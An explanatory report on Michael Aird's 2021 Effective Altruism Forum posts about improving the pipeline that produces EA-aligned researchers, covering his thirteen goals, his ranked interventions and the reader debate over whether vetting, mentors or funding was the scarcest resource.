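# Michael Aird's goals for improving the EA-aligned research pipeline

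## The problem the post was written to address

On 21 May 2021, Michael Aird published *Goals we might have when taking actions to improve the EA-aligned research pipeline* on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He briefly explains thirteen goals for efforts to produce more and better research on the questions the movement cares about. He wrote the post mainly for people who run or fund such efforts, for example research fellowships, and secondarily for aspiring researchers.

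Aird was then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, which does research to influence funders and other decision-makers in the movement. It had introduced him in December 2020 as an associate researcher with a background in psychology and teaching. He later co-directed the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and worked at RAND, an American policy research organisation. According to Longview Philanthropy's profile of Aird, he is now its AI Program Director, in charge of its AI grants, and sits on the board of MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers.

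Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Its participants often call themselves EAs. Their causes include malaria, the treatment of farmed animals and the risk of human extinction. Extinction risk matters most to people who accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom".

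The effective altruism (EA) movement needs to know which problems are large and which remedies work, so it relies heavily on research. "EA-aligned" research means research on questions chosen for how much the answers could help the world. Think tanks, university departments and EA organisations can all do it. The "research pipeline" is the processes by which people become researchers and questions become finished research.

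Aird had many research pipelines in mind, not the single line from newcomer to senior researcher that the word "pipeline" suggests. He explained this when Linchuan Zhang, a colleague at Rethink Priorities, asked which part of the line he meant. The pipelines cross and feed one another. Some turn newcomers into researchers, while others bring established academics to more important topics or help people who already do this research do it faster and better.

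### Three ingredients that combine badly

Aird had set out the puzzle on 11 May 2021 in *Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline*, the introduction to a series of posts (a "sequence" on the Forum). Many people want to do EA-aligned research and have the skills for it, or could acquire them. Researchers have identified many questions that look important and remain open, and funders would happily pay for high-quality work on them. The puzzle is why these people, questions and funds are not better matched.

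Aird thought the EA-aligned research pipeline worked only in part. It produced new researchers and research more slowly than he wanted, and at any given time plenty of each ingredient it needed went unused. It also took a lot of experienced people's time, through one-to-one career advice and mentoring and through long hiring rounds and grant evaluations. And it produced too many of what he called misfires, such as an aspiring researcher picking a question of little importance or an employer passing over an excellent candidate.

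The rest of the series follows from this problem. Aird published a diagnosis on 14 May 2021, the goals a week later, and *Intervention options for improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* on 28 May. That post covers nineteen possible interventions, meaning deliberate efforts to improve the pipeline, such as fellowships, funds or websites. A post on how EAs could make better use of universities and other outside institutions for training followed on 11 September. He also promised a post on a database of research questions, but did not publish it in the series. Aird deliberately put the goals before the solutions. His first draft of the introduction summarised the solutions straight away, and some of its readers advised him to hold them back until people had thought about the problem.

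### The diagnosis

Aird lists ten observations in *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* They make most sense as one chain of causes, starting with the employer.

Aird thought it was clear that there are many important open questions. His main evidence was a directory of them that he had compiled, though he granted that many entries were probably low priority or already answered. Organisations and funders want people to work on these questions, but only if they can trust those people to do the work well without much training or vetting (judging whether a person or project deserves a job or grant). A newcomer with no track record cannot easily meet that condition. Experienced people have to assess the newcomer and the proposed project, then supervise the work. Often the same few people will have to do both, and they also have their own research to do.

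Aird used the term "aspiring/junior researchers" for people with little or no experience of EA-aligned research who want to do some. Some want a research career, or want to find out whether one would suit them. Others want to learn something they can use elsewhere, as a civil servant who needs to understand AI might. Still others have to write a thesis anyway and would like it to be useful. Aird warned that these groups run into different difficulties and need different help.

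Employers' difficulty in telling who is good causes problems for both unsuitable and suitable candidates. Many aspiring researchers would do more good in other work but have trouble finding that out, because they learn very little from being rejected for a job with hundreds of applicants. So they keep applying and training, which takes up their time and that of the people who read their applications. Others who are suited to research never apply, or apply repeatedly without success. Aird suggested that this "may often" be because organisations and funders lack the capacity to vet, train and manage them. Within hours, readers were disputing how much of the problem was due to vetting.

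People can seemingly get around the need for an employer by doing some research alone and showing it to others. Aird thought more EAs should try this, and that a trial could take as little as ten hours spent on a blog post. It would also help people unsuited to research, since they could find out early and stop. But many people never start, or start much later than they could have. Some cannot cut their paid hours. Some cannot find a question that is both worth answering and within their abilities, or have one but do not know how to break it into parts. Others fear they will do it badly without a mentor, or feel they need somebody's permission.

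Those who do start often hit the same obstacles later. They choose a weaker question than they could have, miss earlier work on it, or lose motivation because they have nobody to report to. Many are unsure who should read the result, so it may never reach the people who could criticise it, act on it or hire its author. Even an organisation that is impressed by the work and wants to hire the person may lack the money or a manager to take them on. Independent work can therefore replace some of the vetting, but it doesn't ease the shortage of managers.

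Aird also considered the huge number of researchers with no connection to EA, who could in principle do their projects on more important questions. David Reinstein, an economist who had commented on Aird's drafts, later wrote that Aird had underplayed this potential. In his experience, many academics go into research partly to make the world better, which puts them much closer to EA's priorities than the general public is. He thought the movement could win more of them over.

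In 2021, existing remedies included a handful of research training programmes (fixed-term internships or fellowships in which junior people do research under a mentor), Aird's directory of questions, and conversations between senior and junior people. Aird thought these were fairly good but too small, and that they took too much of senior people's time. Collections of questions such as his own save some of that time, but they often lack guidance on which questions matter most, what sort of person each one suits, and where to begin.

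His last, more hopeful observation is that many senior EAs would gladly give a little time if someone used it efficiently. They might take one or two half-hour calls, or comment on a shared list of research topics. He based this on conversations with senior and junior people and on how many senior EAs had agreed to mentor in existing programmes. This can be consistent with his point that senior time is scarce, since a person with no room to supervise an intern all summer may still have half an hour. But the spare time comes mostly in short blocks, which can help someone choose a research question but can't replace a manager. The lack of managers is what leaves the impressive independent researcher without a job.

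### 665 applications for about ten places

The most concrete evidence in the series is in a footnote to the introduction. Rethink Priorities had just received about 665 applications for a summer research internship with about ten places. At the second stage, it rejected many applicants who seemed potentially quite promising. At the third, Aird wrote, it rejected some applicants it was fairly confident it would have been happy to hire with somewhat more funding and management capacity.

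Nine visiting fellows and two interns worked at Rethink Priorities between June and September 2021, according to *2021 fellowship and internship program at Rethink Priorities*. These eleven people were roughly one in sixty of those who applied. The places covered farmed and wild animal welfare, surveys of the EA movement, longtermism and operations, so the shortage of places was not limited to one cause.

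The ratio alone proves little, because desirable jobs attract many applicants everywhere. Aird acknowledged this, but suspected that EA-aligned research was an unusually extreme case. Junior researchers also had few longtermist openings that summer, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which was advertising its own ten-week internship that April, and the fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was not running (SERI, 2021). Some of the 665 might have applied elsewhere in another year.

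The third-stage rejections are more informative because Rethink Priorities had by then vetted the applicants and was fairly confident in them, but still could not take them. These rejections are therefore evidence of too little money and too few managers, and hardly at all of difficulty in vetting. The second-stage rejections are better evidence of that difficulty, because the organisation turned away promising people without finding out how good they were.

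The example is also in tension with the claim that funders would happily pay. In December 2020, Rethink Priorities told Forum readers that it had the management capacity and the candidates to grow if it had more money. A year later, it still described itself as short of funding, with far more qualified applicants than it could hire. Aird answers that funders have trouble judging organisations, just as organisations have trouble judging applicants, so available money can fail to reach organisations that would use it well. He added that he was not claiming that extra funding had stopped being useful. His reply is reasonable, but it makes "there are many funders" a weaker claim than it first appears, since an employer needs a funder who has already been convinced.

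The summer internships bore out the concern about managers. One of the programme's two aims was to give staff practice in managing people, and afterwards the managers advised the organisation to consider how much supervision they could reasonably provide before it agreed to host anyone. Some of the interns went on to permanent jobs at employers including Founders Pledge, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Rethink Priorities itself, which Rethink Priorities (2021) counted among its achievements for the year. A few supervised months may have given those employers the confidence to hire them. But the interns were the eleven strongest of 665 candidates, and they might have found such jobs anyway.

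Aird was acting on his own diagnosis at the time. In a comment under the interventions post, he said he had chosen Rethink Priorities over other offers partly because it seemed able to grow and he might later manage people there. He had spent substantial time on its first internship programme, and was mostly testing whether research management suited him.

### How far this concerns AI safety

The diagnosis covers research on every EA cause, but Aird says his framing probably leans towards longtermist research, "global priorities" research (on what the world's most important problems are), and work done outside universities and written for EA readers. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is one of several longtermist fields, and the posts mention it only in passing. Besides the civil servant, Aird mentions an automated research assistant called Elicit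 and cites the Centre for the Governance of AI's research agenda as a way of making EA topics easier for academics to take up.

The most substantial link is in a comment under the goals post, where Aird recommended the final section of an essay on AI governance by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and said that its ideas apply, with some modifications, to many other fields. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from researchers growing more competent and gaining authority, and from the field becoming able to absorb and train junior people, rather than from answers to the research questions. If that is right, a programme that produces mediocre papers and good researchers may still be a success. But Dafoe added that most people may best build this competence and capacity by concentrating on good research.

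None of the ten observations depends on AI. They apply to AI safety to the extent that newcomers to the field are hard to judge and mentors are scarce, but Aird gave no separate evidence that either is true there. His career has since focused much more on AI than the posts did.

### What the diagnosis rests on

When Aird wrote the series, he had done about eleven full-time months of research at EA organisations and about six in academia, which yielded one paper. He had thought about the subject a good deal since early 2020, and he spent roughly fifty hours writing, editing and discussing the posts. He had not gone into metascience, the study of how research works. He also had not surveyed or interviewed the people he was writing about, which he called a weakness.

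The ten observations mostly reflect the view from inside a small organisation that was hiring. Someone there sees the good applicants being turned away and the managers with no time left, but would find it much harder to notice academics who never heard of the job. The observation about outside researchers is therefore the least well supported of the ten. Aird also left open whether the movement needs more fairly good researchers or a few exceptional ones, and he regretted saying little about how research reaches the people who could use it.

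Aird wrote that the existing pipeline was far better than nothing, was improving, and was probably better than those of most comparable fields. He worried that his title gave the impression that it was terrible. He had not done interviews or surveys, and he recommended them to anyone thinking of spending heavily on improving the pipeline.

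## The thirteen goals and what each one asks for

Aird wrote the list of goals to help organisers decide which of the problems in his ten observations a fellowship or a website should try to fix. He hoped it would stop people forgetting aims they cared about, and get them to consider how much each one mattered to them relative to the rest. He didn't rank or weight the goals, and he told readers to think for themselves about which ones applied to their case.

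| Group | Goal | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Helping junior researchers do more good later | Knowledge and skills | Participants gain knowledge, habits and ways of thinking that help them do valuable things afterwards |
| | Network-building | Participants get to know each other, their mentors and other people in the field |
| | Testing fit | Participants find out whether research, or a particular field or topic, suits them |
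| | Credible signals of fit | Employers and funders get evidence they can trust about who would do a role well |
| | Career planning | Participants get time, guidance, encouragement and feedback for planning their careers |
| Improving the pipeline | Learning about the intervention | Organisers find out how well it works and get better at running it |
| | Mentor and manager training | Mentors and managers become more skilled and confident |
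| | Getting resources | Organisers secure the money and mentor time to continue or improve |
| Other goals | Direct impact | The research that participants produce during the intervention does some good itself |
| | Awareness and inclination | People learn about EA ideas and causes, and look on them more favourably |
| | Diversity | EA, an organisation or a field gains and keeps people from under-represented groups or with uncommon ways of thinking |
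| | Enjoyment | Participants and mentors have a pleasant time |
| | Avoiding downside risks | Organisers avoid doing harm by accident |

### What junior researchers should gain

Aird's skills goal covers technique, "research taste" (roughly, a sense of which questions and approaches are worth pursuing), and habits such as directing one's own work. The goal is met if these help the person do something valuable later, so a participant who leaves for a government job and uses them there counts as a success.

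Contacts can help a newcomer find a project, someone who will vouch for them, or someone who knows something useful about their topic. MATS, the AI safety fellowship, surveyed its alumni in 2024. Of those who answered, 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme, 54% had met a mentor or adviser, and 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. Only 46% of alumni answered, so these figures may overstate how often alumni made connections.

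By fit, Aird means both whether people are good at research and whether they like it. A test of fit can succeed by showing someone that research doesn't suit them, which makes the usual headline figure, the share of alumni working in the field, hard to interpret. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Some of the other 20% may have learned in twelve weeks that the work didn't suit them, when finding out would otherwise have taken years. That would be a good result under this goal.

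The post covers career planning in one sentence. This goal is worth separating from testing fit because a participant can learn a lot about what suits them and still not know what to apply for next.

### Credible signals of fit

Aird explains this goal at the greatest length, which makes sense because so much of his diagnosis concerns employers who cannot tell which applicants to trust. A good signal helps people get roles they should get. It may also keep people out of roles they should not get. Aird thought this less important, though it could sometimes be better for the person as well as for everyone else. A good signal also saves time for whoever finds and assesses candidates. Hiring rounds are expensive, and excellent people sometimes never enter them.

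The obvious way to produce a signal is to help someone finish work that shows what they can do. Organisers can also help the work reach people who might use it, since a satisfied reader can later act as a reference. A mentor learns things about a person that can't be learned from a paper, such as how they take criticism, and can tell others or hire the person.

Finally, Aird suggests, with a "maybe", that a programme can make failure more informative. Someone with no finished research who never had a mentor or a free summer may have been unlucky. If the same person has a well-run fellowship and still produces nothing, an employer has more reason to doubt them. A programme can therefore serve this goal while hurting some participants' job prospects.

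He discussed referrals separately, in a comment under the post, warning that his notes were neither especially important nor well informed. He saw two main ways in which a recommendation could get someone a job they should have:

- Some EA organisations hire through their networks without advertising. A programme organiser who hears of such a vacancy can put a participant forward. (Other employers do this too, but the organiser probably won't hear about it, and the employer might not care what the organiser thinks.)
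- Advertised vacancies also miss good people, who haven't heard of the job, have ruled themselves out or doubt that applying is worth the time. An organiser can urge them to apply, or tell employers about them.

But Aird doubted that either mattered much. He believed advertised hiring was more common than hiring through networks, and leaned towards thinking network hiring should be rarer still. He also suspected that someone who would excel in a role had a decent chance of being recommended anyway, for instance after doing well in another organisation's work test.

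The second doubt is weaker than it looks, because if another organisation passes the name along, a referral has still helped, and only this programme's referral was replaceable. Both doubts also concern whether the right person gets the job, not the time that referrals save, which Aird mentioned only at the end of his comment. He discussed this further a week later in the interventions post, where he proposed that organisations send each other more of their promising candidates, perhaps with more information attached, and let those candidates skip more of the next selection process. If experienced assessors are as scarce as he believed, most of the value of referrals probably comes from saving their time.

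Later evidence on signals is suggestive at best. Just over half of the alumni who answered MATS's survey had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. When MATS asked how the fellowship had helped in those rounds, 49% credited better research or technical skills and 38% credited "legible career capital", meaning credentials outsiders can easily read. A signal can also lead mainly to more training. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that 21.5% had done more than one. At ERA, a Cambridge fellowship, 9.5% of fellows had done another fellowship beforehand and 20.2% did another afterwards. These figures could mean that other programmes respected the ERA credential, or that it was not enough to get fellows a job.

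Aird did not say how to tell whether any of his goals was being met. For this first group of goals, this report suggests that one sign is an employer or funder outside the programme giving a participant paid work and being able to say which piece of work or mentor's reference persuaded them. This would miss people who rightly gave up on research, so organisers would also need to ask participants what they had ruled out and why.

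### Why a programme can please its participants and still fall short

All thirteen goals concern the pipeline in some way, so the second group's name is slightly misleading. Its three goals are about what remains after the participants leave.

Aird's goal of "learning about the intervention" is for organisers to find out how useful it is, how to improve it, and whether to build variants, for example for PhD students or people outside the EA community. The goal also includes the practice organisers get by running the intervention.

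A programme's usefulness is difficult to measure. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* critiques the evidence that such programmes offer for themselves, and it rates MATS among the most transparent of those it covers. Even so, MATS had no comparison group, and its survey results combined alumni who said that an outcome "possibly" would not have happened without the programme with those who said "probably". In the same survey, 30% of alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it picks people rather than how much it helps them, which is what a funder wants to know.

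Mentors can improve through experience, through tips and reading, or through formal training, and they can then use what they learn at their own organisations as well as in the programme. In Aird's public list of such reading, *Collection of collections of resources relevant to (research) management, mentorship, training, etc*, his usual first recommendation is a set of notes on the book *Managing to Change the World*. There is some evidence that experience matters. According to MATS, the mentors who gave its fellows less value generally had very little time for them or had done less mentoring before. Training can help with inexperience but not with a lack of time. A programme that lets beginners practise mentoring may also serve its current participants slightly worse for the sake of later ones.

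Organisers mainly need funding and mentor time. Aird also listed advisers and "advocates", such as a faculty member who helps a programme get its university's official endorsement. To win funding, organisers have to make it clear enough that the intervention is promising. To keep mentors, they have to stay on good terms with them and match them with people who seem promising and suit them. Aird noted that achieving this goal is only good if the intervention deserves the resources. This caveat is important because an organiser with a good story and a poor programme can still achieve the goal, which leaves less money and mentor time for other work.

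Suppose that ten people spend a summer on a fellowship, learn a great deal and find good jobs. But the organisers kept no record of what helped, the mentors were all experienced already, and several of them found the summer a chore. No funder can tell whether the fellowship made any difference. The programme has done very well on the first group of goals but failed on the second, and the next ten people will be no easier to help. Even a well-reviewed programme may not run again. Participants rated the 2020 fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) highly, but it did not run in 2021. FHI's *Summer Research Fellowship* page gave no reason for the gap, so a lack of money or mentors is only one possible explanation.

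One measure for this group, again not from Aird's post, would be the share of mentors who volunteer for a second round once they know how much work the first one took. This is easy to count, and mentors have less reason than participants to be polite.

### Direct impact, and Dafoe's two models of research

Aird put useful research among the "other goals", though a newcomer might expect it to be the main purpose of a research programme. He defined it narrowly as the good done by what participants produce during the intervention, excluding what they do later with better skills or a better job. He did not explain why he placed it there, but the essay by Allan Dafoe that he recommended offers a reason.

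Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and is now Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) treats research as valuable if it supplies "assets" that help company heads, diplomats, generals and others make good decisions when they one day face important choices about AI. These assets include written answers to questions and competent advisers whom the decision-makers trust.

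In Dafoe's "product model", research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. This model suits applied work on a well-defined problem, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine. Dafoe thought researchers help keep it popular because a concrete story about results helps them win grants and their careers depend heavily on publications. In his "field building model", research is valuable mainly because it makes researchers more competent and authoritative, broadens the field's mix of expertise, and improves how newcomers are trained, assessed and placed.

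Dafoe put this wider value at 80% in AI governance because he expected almost any blueprint for the international control of AI to fail if someone wrote it many years ahead. He drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched their political consequences, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see some of the dangers early. But the attempts at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have foreseen, including the personalities of the negotiators. By then the useful thing was to have experts who could adapt what they knew and who had the trust of people in power.

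His advice to focus on good research anyway resembles how governments fund basic science. They choose projects mostly on the merits of the research, but justify the spending largely by the expertise, networks and businesses that come with it.

The 80% is Dafoe's personal judgement, and he shows no calculation. He had built an organisation in the field, so he was well placed to see the benefits of field building and perhaps inclined to rate them highly. He gave a lower figure for technical AI safety, where he thought the written product accounted for more of the value, but still less than half. He expected the product model to fit better as particular problems became clearer and more urgent and called for a written solution. Governments have drafted a good deal of AI law since 2020, so by his reasoning the share outside the product has probably fallen.

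The estimate may be too low for a training programme, though, because Dafoe was writing about research in general. Beginners' papers are presumably worth less than experts' papers, and beginners have more to learn. Most of the benefits Dafoe lists under field building also appear among Aird's goals, as skills, networks, signals and mentor training. His estimate therefore gives at least a rough idea of how much weight direct impact should get relative to those goals, which Aird never tried to work out.

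The usefulness of the output still matters. Under the interventions post, Aird reproduced a reply by Buck Shlegeris from a question-and-answer session with the EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker. Shlegeris thought mentors should make it a key goal that their interns do things the mentors find useful. Otherwise, he warned, mentors are tempted not to really try to make the experience worthwhile. If he is right, pursuing direct impact also serves the skills goal.

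### The remaining four goals

Aird took the terms "awareness" and "inclination" from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?*, which uses them in a model of when building a movement does more good than working directly on its causes. Awareness is whether someone knows about the movement, and inclination is how favourably they regard it. Aird applies both terms to mentors and onlookers as well as participants. Good events and fairly good research might give all of them a better view of EA, and they might then donate more, plan their careers differently or choose more important research topics. The distinction is useful because a badly run programme could raise awareness while lowering inclination.

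Diversity in the list covers both demographic diversity, meaning who people are, and cognitive diversity, meaning differences in their perspectives or in how they process information. Aird warned that improving one will not necessarily improve the other, though recruiting and keeping new kinds of people can often improve both. In a footnote, he added that organisers can protect the unusual views people already hold by reducing the pressure to conform and encouraging people to form and share their own impressions.

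Aird gives enjoyment one line and does not say whether he valued it for itself or for its effects. One effect is presumably that mentors who enjoyed the summer are easier to recruit again.

Aird named four downside risks:

- **Information hazards**, which arise when spreading true information could cause harm. Details of how to make a virus more dangerous are the standard example.
- **Damage to reputation or relationships**, whether those of EA as a whole or of an important organisation, cause or community.
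- **Harm to a participant's career prospects** that is hard to reverse.
- **Pushing people too far towards or away from** research roles, or jobs at explicitly EA organisations.

The risks to careers are the easiest to overlook because the people affected tend to leave quietly. MATS asked its alumni whether the programme had made any of their outcomes worse. Many said no. One thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, and another said time away had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor. A third came away feeling they had no place in AI safety, then wondered whether this realisation was "for the better". An organiser would struggle to tell whether that last case was a harm or a successful test of fit.

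These five goals are too different for one sign to cover them all. For direct impact, a reasonable sign (also not Aird's) is that someone outside the programme can name a decision they made differently because of a participant's research. For the risks, organisers could ask MATS's question of people who dropped out as well.

### Where the list came from and what it leaves out

Aird adapted the thirteen goals from a list he had made for a research training programme he did not name. He acknowledged that he might have arrived at different goals if he had started with other types of intervention.

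Because of this origin, some of the goals don't fit other kinds of project. Goals about training mentors or a cohort's enjoyment don't apply to a public database of research questions. If a funder wants to interest an established professor in a neglected question, the whole first group of goals is about other people. Linchuan Zhang raised a similar gap in a comment on the interventions post, which he thought was missing a route by which people who are already senior researchers become interested in EA. He offered the economist Michael Kremer and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as potential examples. Aird replied that some of his options partly covered this route but that he had not emphasised it enough.

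The goals also overlap, as Aird said. A contact who can vouch for someone belongs under both networks and signals. Aird was unsure whether well-founded confidence belonged with skills or with testing fit. Writing one good paper might build skills, provide a signal and have direct impact, so adding up scores across the list risks counting the same benefit several times.

The most serious omission is how research reaches the people who could use it, a gap that Aird acknowledged for the whole series. The goals post comes closest to discussing this under credible signals, where finding the right readers is a way for the author to get noticed. Under direct impact, Aird assumes that somebody reads the work and acts on it. In Dafoe's terms, he describes how to build up the assets but says very little about the decisions they are meant to support.

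Programmes can work on this. On ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page, a 2025 fellow credits the fellowship with a big effect on the "dissemination strategy" for a project called Deep Ignorance. The fellow says advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows led the team to focus on getting the work to people at the leading AI companies. ERA chose the testimonial for its own website, and it contains no information about whether anyone at those companies changed anything as a result.

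## Which shortage matters most: the replies of 2021 and the evidence of 2026

Aird's list of goals provoked no debate. On a mirror of the Forum, the only comments under the post are three of his own. The post got 22 points, the Forum's measure of net votes, which was fewer than his diagnosis (70), his interventions post (49), and a comment by Linchuan Zhang under the interventions post (24).

Readers argued instead about which shortage was holding the pipeline back, mostly under those two posts and in a question-and-answer session with the EA Infrastructure Fund in June 2021. The answer affects how much weight each goal deserves, since a shortage of mentors would make training mentors the top priority, while a shortage of vetting would put credible signals first.

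### Aird's ranking of nineteen interventions

Aird listed his nineteen interventions in very roughly descending order of how important, tractable and neglected he thought they were, considering only their effect on the pipeline. He wondered how far anyone should trust the ranking. He first mentioned the order only in a footnote, but moved it to the summary after a reader, Ben Snodin, found so many loosely organised options a bit overwhelming.

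Buck Shlegeris, one of the managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund, went through the whole list when Aird asked the managers for their views.

| Rank | Aird's intervention | Shlegeris's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create, enlarge or improve research organisations | In favour |
| 2 | Create, enlarge or improve research training programmes | In favour, but willing mentors are scarce |
| 3 | Increase or improve grantmaking capacity | Good, but not much of a limit on research |
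| 4 | Expand Effective Thesis, which coaches students on thesis topics, or build similar services | Not excited, at least for longtermist research |
| 5 | Help EAs use outside institutions for training | No view, since Aird had not yet published the details |
| 6 | Get people outside EA to do more research on priority topics | Hard to achieve |
| 7 | Build a database of research questions | Pessimistic |
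| 8 | Use Elicit or a similar research assistant | Pessimistic, but unsure |
| 9 | Forecast the impact of projects | Worth some effort |
| 10 | Add options for collaboration, mentorship and feedback | Better with senior researchers than among juniors |
| 11 | Improve the vetting of researchers and share the results | In favour |
| 12 | Improve career advice and networking | Good, but needs people willing to talk to a great many newcomers |
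| 13 | Reduce living costs while people test their fit | Unsure that it beats giving them money |
| 14 | Create educational materials | Unsure |
| 15 | Build market-like mechanisms for funding good work | Loves the idea, but not for this purpose |
| 16 | Make better use of online forums | In favour |
| 17 | Increase the number of aspiring and junior researchers | Exceptional ones are scarce |
| 18 | Increase funding for research | Almost entirely useless |
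| 19 | Publish case studies of success | A good use of someone's time |

Aird put research organisations first because he thought they should employ a substantial share of EA-aligned researchers and do much of the vetting and training. He suggested that organisations and training programmes might make each other more valuable, because organisations offer permanent jobs to programme graduates and programmes supply organisations with already vetted candidates. He used "grantmaking capacity" to mean people's ability to evaluate or create funding opportunities, not the money itself.

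The goal of having more junior researchers ranked 17th because the pipeline seemed to have a greater shortage of people with particular skills, and of capacity to train, vet and employ newcomers. Aird still thought a larger pool would have benefits, since some of the extra people would become useful researchers and employers would have a better choice of candidates for existing jobs. But repeated rejection might put people off EA altogether, and careless work might damage the field's credibility.

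Aird's low ranking for funding applies only to money meant to produce research fairly directly. He thought that money for improving the pipeline, such as paying for a fellowship, might do more good because it could target the main shortages. A funder could therefore accept his ranking and still spend heavily on the first three items.

### Were good projects scarce, or people to judge them?

The dispute over vetting began about two hours after Aird published his diagnosis. He had cited an older Forum post, "EA is vetting-constrained", and a reader called AllAmericanBreakfast replied that grantmakers commenting on that post seemed to disagree with its title. Denise Melchin, of a fund for movement-building projects, thought her area lacked mentoring and active outreach more than vetting, and said the fund received only about twelve applications a round. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, a large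 funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, said that vetting was not precisely the problem and that applicants often had a vague idea and needed help sharpening it or finding a team. Jan Kulveit of FHI said that grantmakers often lacked expertise in a project's subject and had to consult a few very busy people.

AllAmericanBreakfast concluded that the movement had solved its money problem and now lacked good projects and people clearly able to carry them out. A good project needs a sharp idea, a proven team, money, outside expertise and often political backing, so increasing the supply of good projects is much harder than raising funds.

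Aird replied that only Melchin's comment supported this, and only for her own area. Zabel had also said that each further grant took more effort, whether to find the project, vet it, change its focus or advise the team, and that the movement needed more experienced grantmakers and mentors. Kulveit's remark about busy experts was itself a reason why vetting might be inadequate.

AllAmericanBreakfast then set out three possible situations: grantmakers run out of money, they run out of good projects, or money and good projects match exactly. Aird said this left out a fourth, in which good projects and money both exist but grantmakers cannot find the projects or tell them from worse ones. He added that grantmakers often don't estimate a project's value, because a quick look suggests it would be too hard to assess. AllAmericanBreakfast accepted that the three-way division worked only if grantmakers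 were already judging projects as well as they could.

Aird took his example of the difficulty from Luke Muehlhauser, who was describing Open Philanthropy's grants in AI governance. Muehlhauser said it was often unclear whether achieving a goal such as tighter regulation would make catastrophe more or less likely. Research might resolve that uncertainty, but hiring more people to read applications would not.

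On 5 June, Aird gave AllAmericanBreakfast's first comment a weak downvote and wrote several paragraphs apologizing and explaining why. He said the Fund's managers had now strongly suggested that they too saw severe vetting constraints. Their answers were more mixed. Shlegeris said the main limits on their giving were the supply of good applicants with good proposals and the managers' capacity to seek out or develop new projects. A second manager agreed, and ranked the capacity to evaluate applications as significant but somewhat lower. A third thought most of the suggested limits applied to some extent.

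These answers support Aird's claim that vetting was one of several constraints. They also support AllAmericanBreakfast's view of which constraint was tightest. Aird and AllAmericanBreakfast were partly answering different questions, and neither had the evidence to decide between their views. A project that nobody trusts looks the same whether it is bad or has not been assessed. To tell which, somebody would have had to re-examine a sample of rejected applications much more carefully and count how many deserved money.

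### Shlegeris's arithmetic

Shlegeris thought mentors were scarcer than people to assess grants. He estimated that if a junior researcher applied with a mentor already willing to supervise them, he could decide on the grant in about two hours, with half an hour for the applicant, half an hour for the mentor and an hour of overhead. Five hours a week over the roughly sixteen weeks of a four-month grant would give him 80 hours, enough to assess 40 people.

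He suggested that researchers could mentor somebody for an hour or two a week. Mentoring the same 40 people would take 40 to 80 hours a week, the working time of one or two full-time staff. Funding each junior takes two hours and mentoring them takes 16 to 32, which is eight to sixteen times as long.

The comparison understates how long grantmaking takes, though. The applicant in the example has already persuaded a mentor, who has therefore done much of the vetting, and Shlegeris does not count that time. He may also have left out other people's time. Aird, who later became a manager of the Fund, guessed that it consulted about three outside people on each grant it approved. The main point still holds, because mentoring would take much longer even if all this tripled the assessment time.

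Shlegeris disagreed with Aird about the number of juniors because he thought the answer depended on how good they were. He had twice met undergraduates at EA conferences whom he immediately wanted to hire, and he would happily have spent ten hours a week managing three more like them, but he didn't know many such people. For people at about the top quarter of research ability among Stanford undergraduates, he thought the limit was more often mentors. He advised people who were promising but not exceptional to first learn something specific, such as machine learning or how to review the biology literature, because they could do this with less help from senior researchers and would then have more to offer them.

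Two undergraduates are not much evidence, and Shlegeris was helping to run a new research organisation, so he would have been especially aware of a shortage of star candidates. But his distinction explains how an employer can reject hundreds of applicants and still complain that it cannot find anyone to hire.

He was also interested in better vetting. He had helped design the interview used by Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers, and wondered about making a similar one for EA. Another participant worried that different interviewers would rate the same person differently, because few people are good at judging others, whatever the method. If so, a standard interview would leave much of the shortage in place.

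Aird challenged him on funding: how could more money be almost useless when the Fund said it could use more? Shlegeris answered that he already knew donors who would pay for nearly anything he wanted to support. He guessed that an extra $100 billion would raise the total value of longtermist work by perhaps 20%. Another participant offered a toy formula:

value = funding^0.2 × talent^0.6

Doubling funding from $100 billion to $200 billion multiplies value by 2^0.2, a gain of about 15%. Doubling talent in the same formula multiplies value by 2^0.6, a gain of about 52%. The participant simply chose the exponents, so the formula reflects their opinion that talent is scarcer and is not evidence for it.

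"Almost entirely useless" is too strong when applied to any single organisation. In the round it had just completed, the Fund gave Rethink Priorities $248,300 to take on nine research interns and do more research on the movement's strategy. Money could still pay for supervised places if an employer had enough managers, and Rethink Priorities had just turned away applicants it wanted.

### Recruiting people who are already senior

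In a highly rated comment, Zhang complained that the interventions neglected established researchers who might become interested in EA, and Aird partly conceded the point. Aird suggested Allan Dafoe as an example of someone who had changed topics when his career was already well under way. Another reader, HowieL, objected that Dafoe had been interested in AI long before then. Dafoe had wanted to study AI as a student, planned to return to it once he had tenure, and contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom after the program AlphaGo showed in 2016 how good machines had become at the board game Go.

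Zhang thought the key question was whether Dafoe would still have made the move if there had been 75% less public writing of the quality of Bostrom's. If so, the writing deserved little credit for recruiting him. Aird replied that the writing would still be useful if it brought an inevitable move forward by five years, and Zhang agreed.

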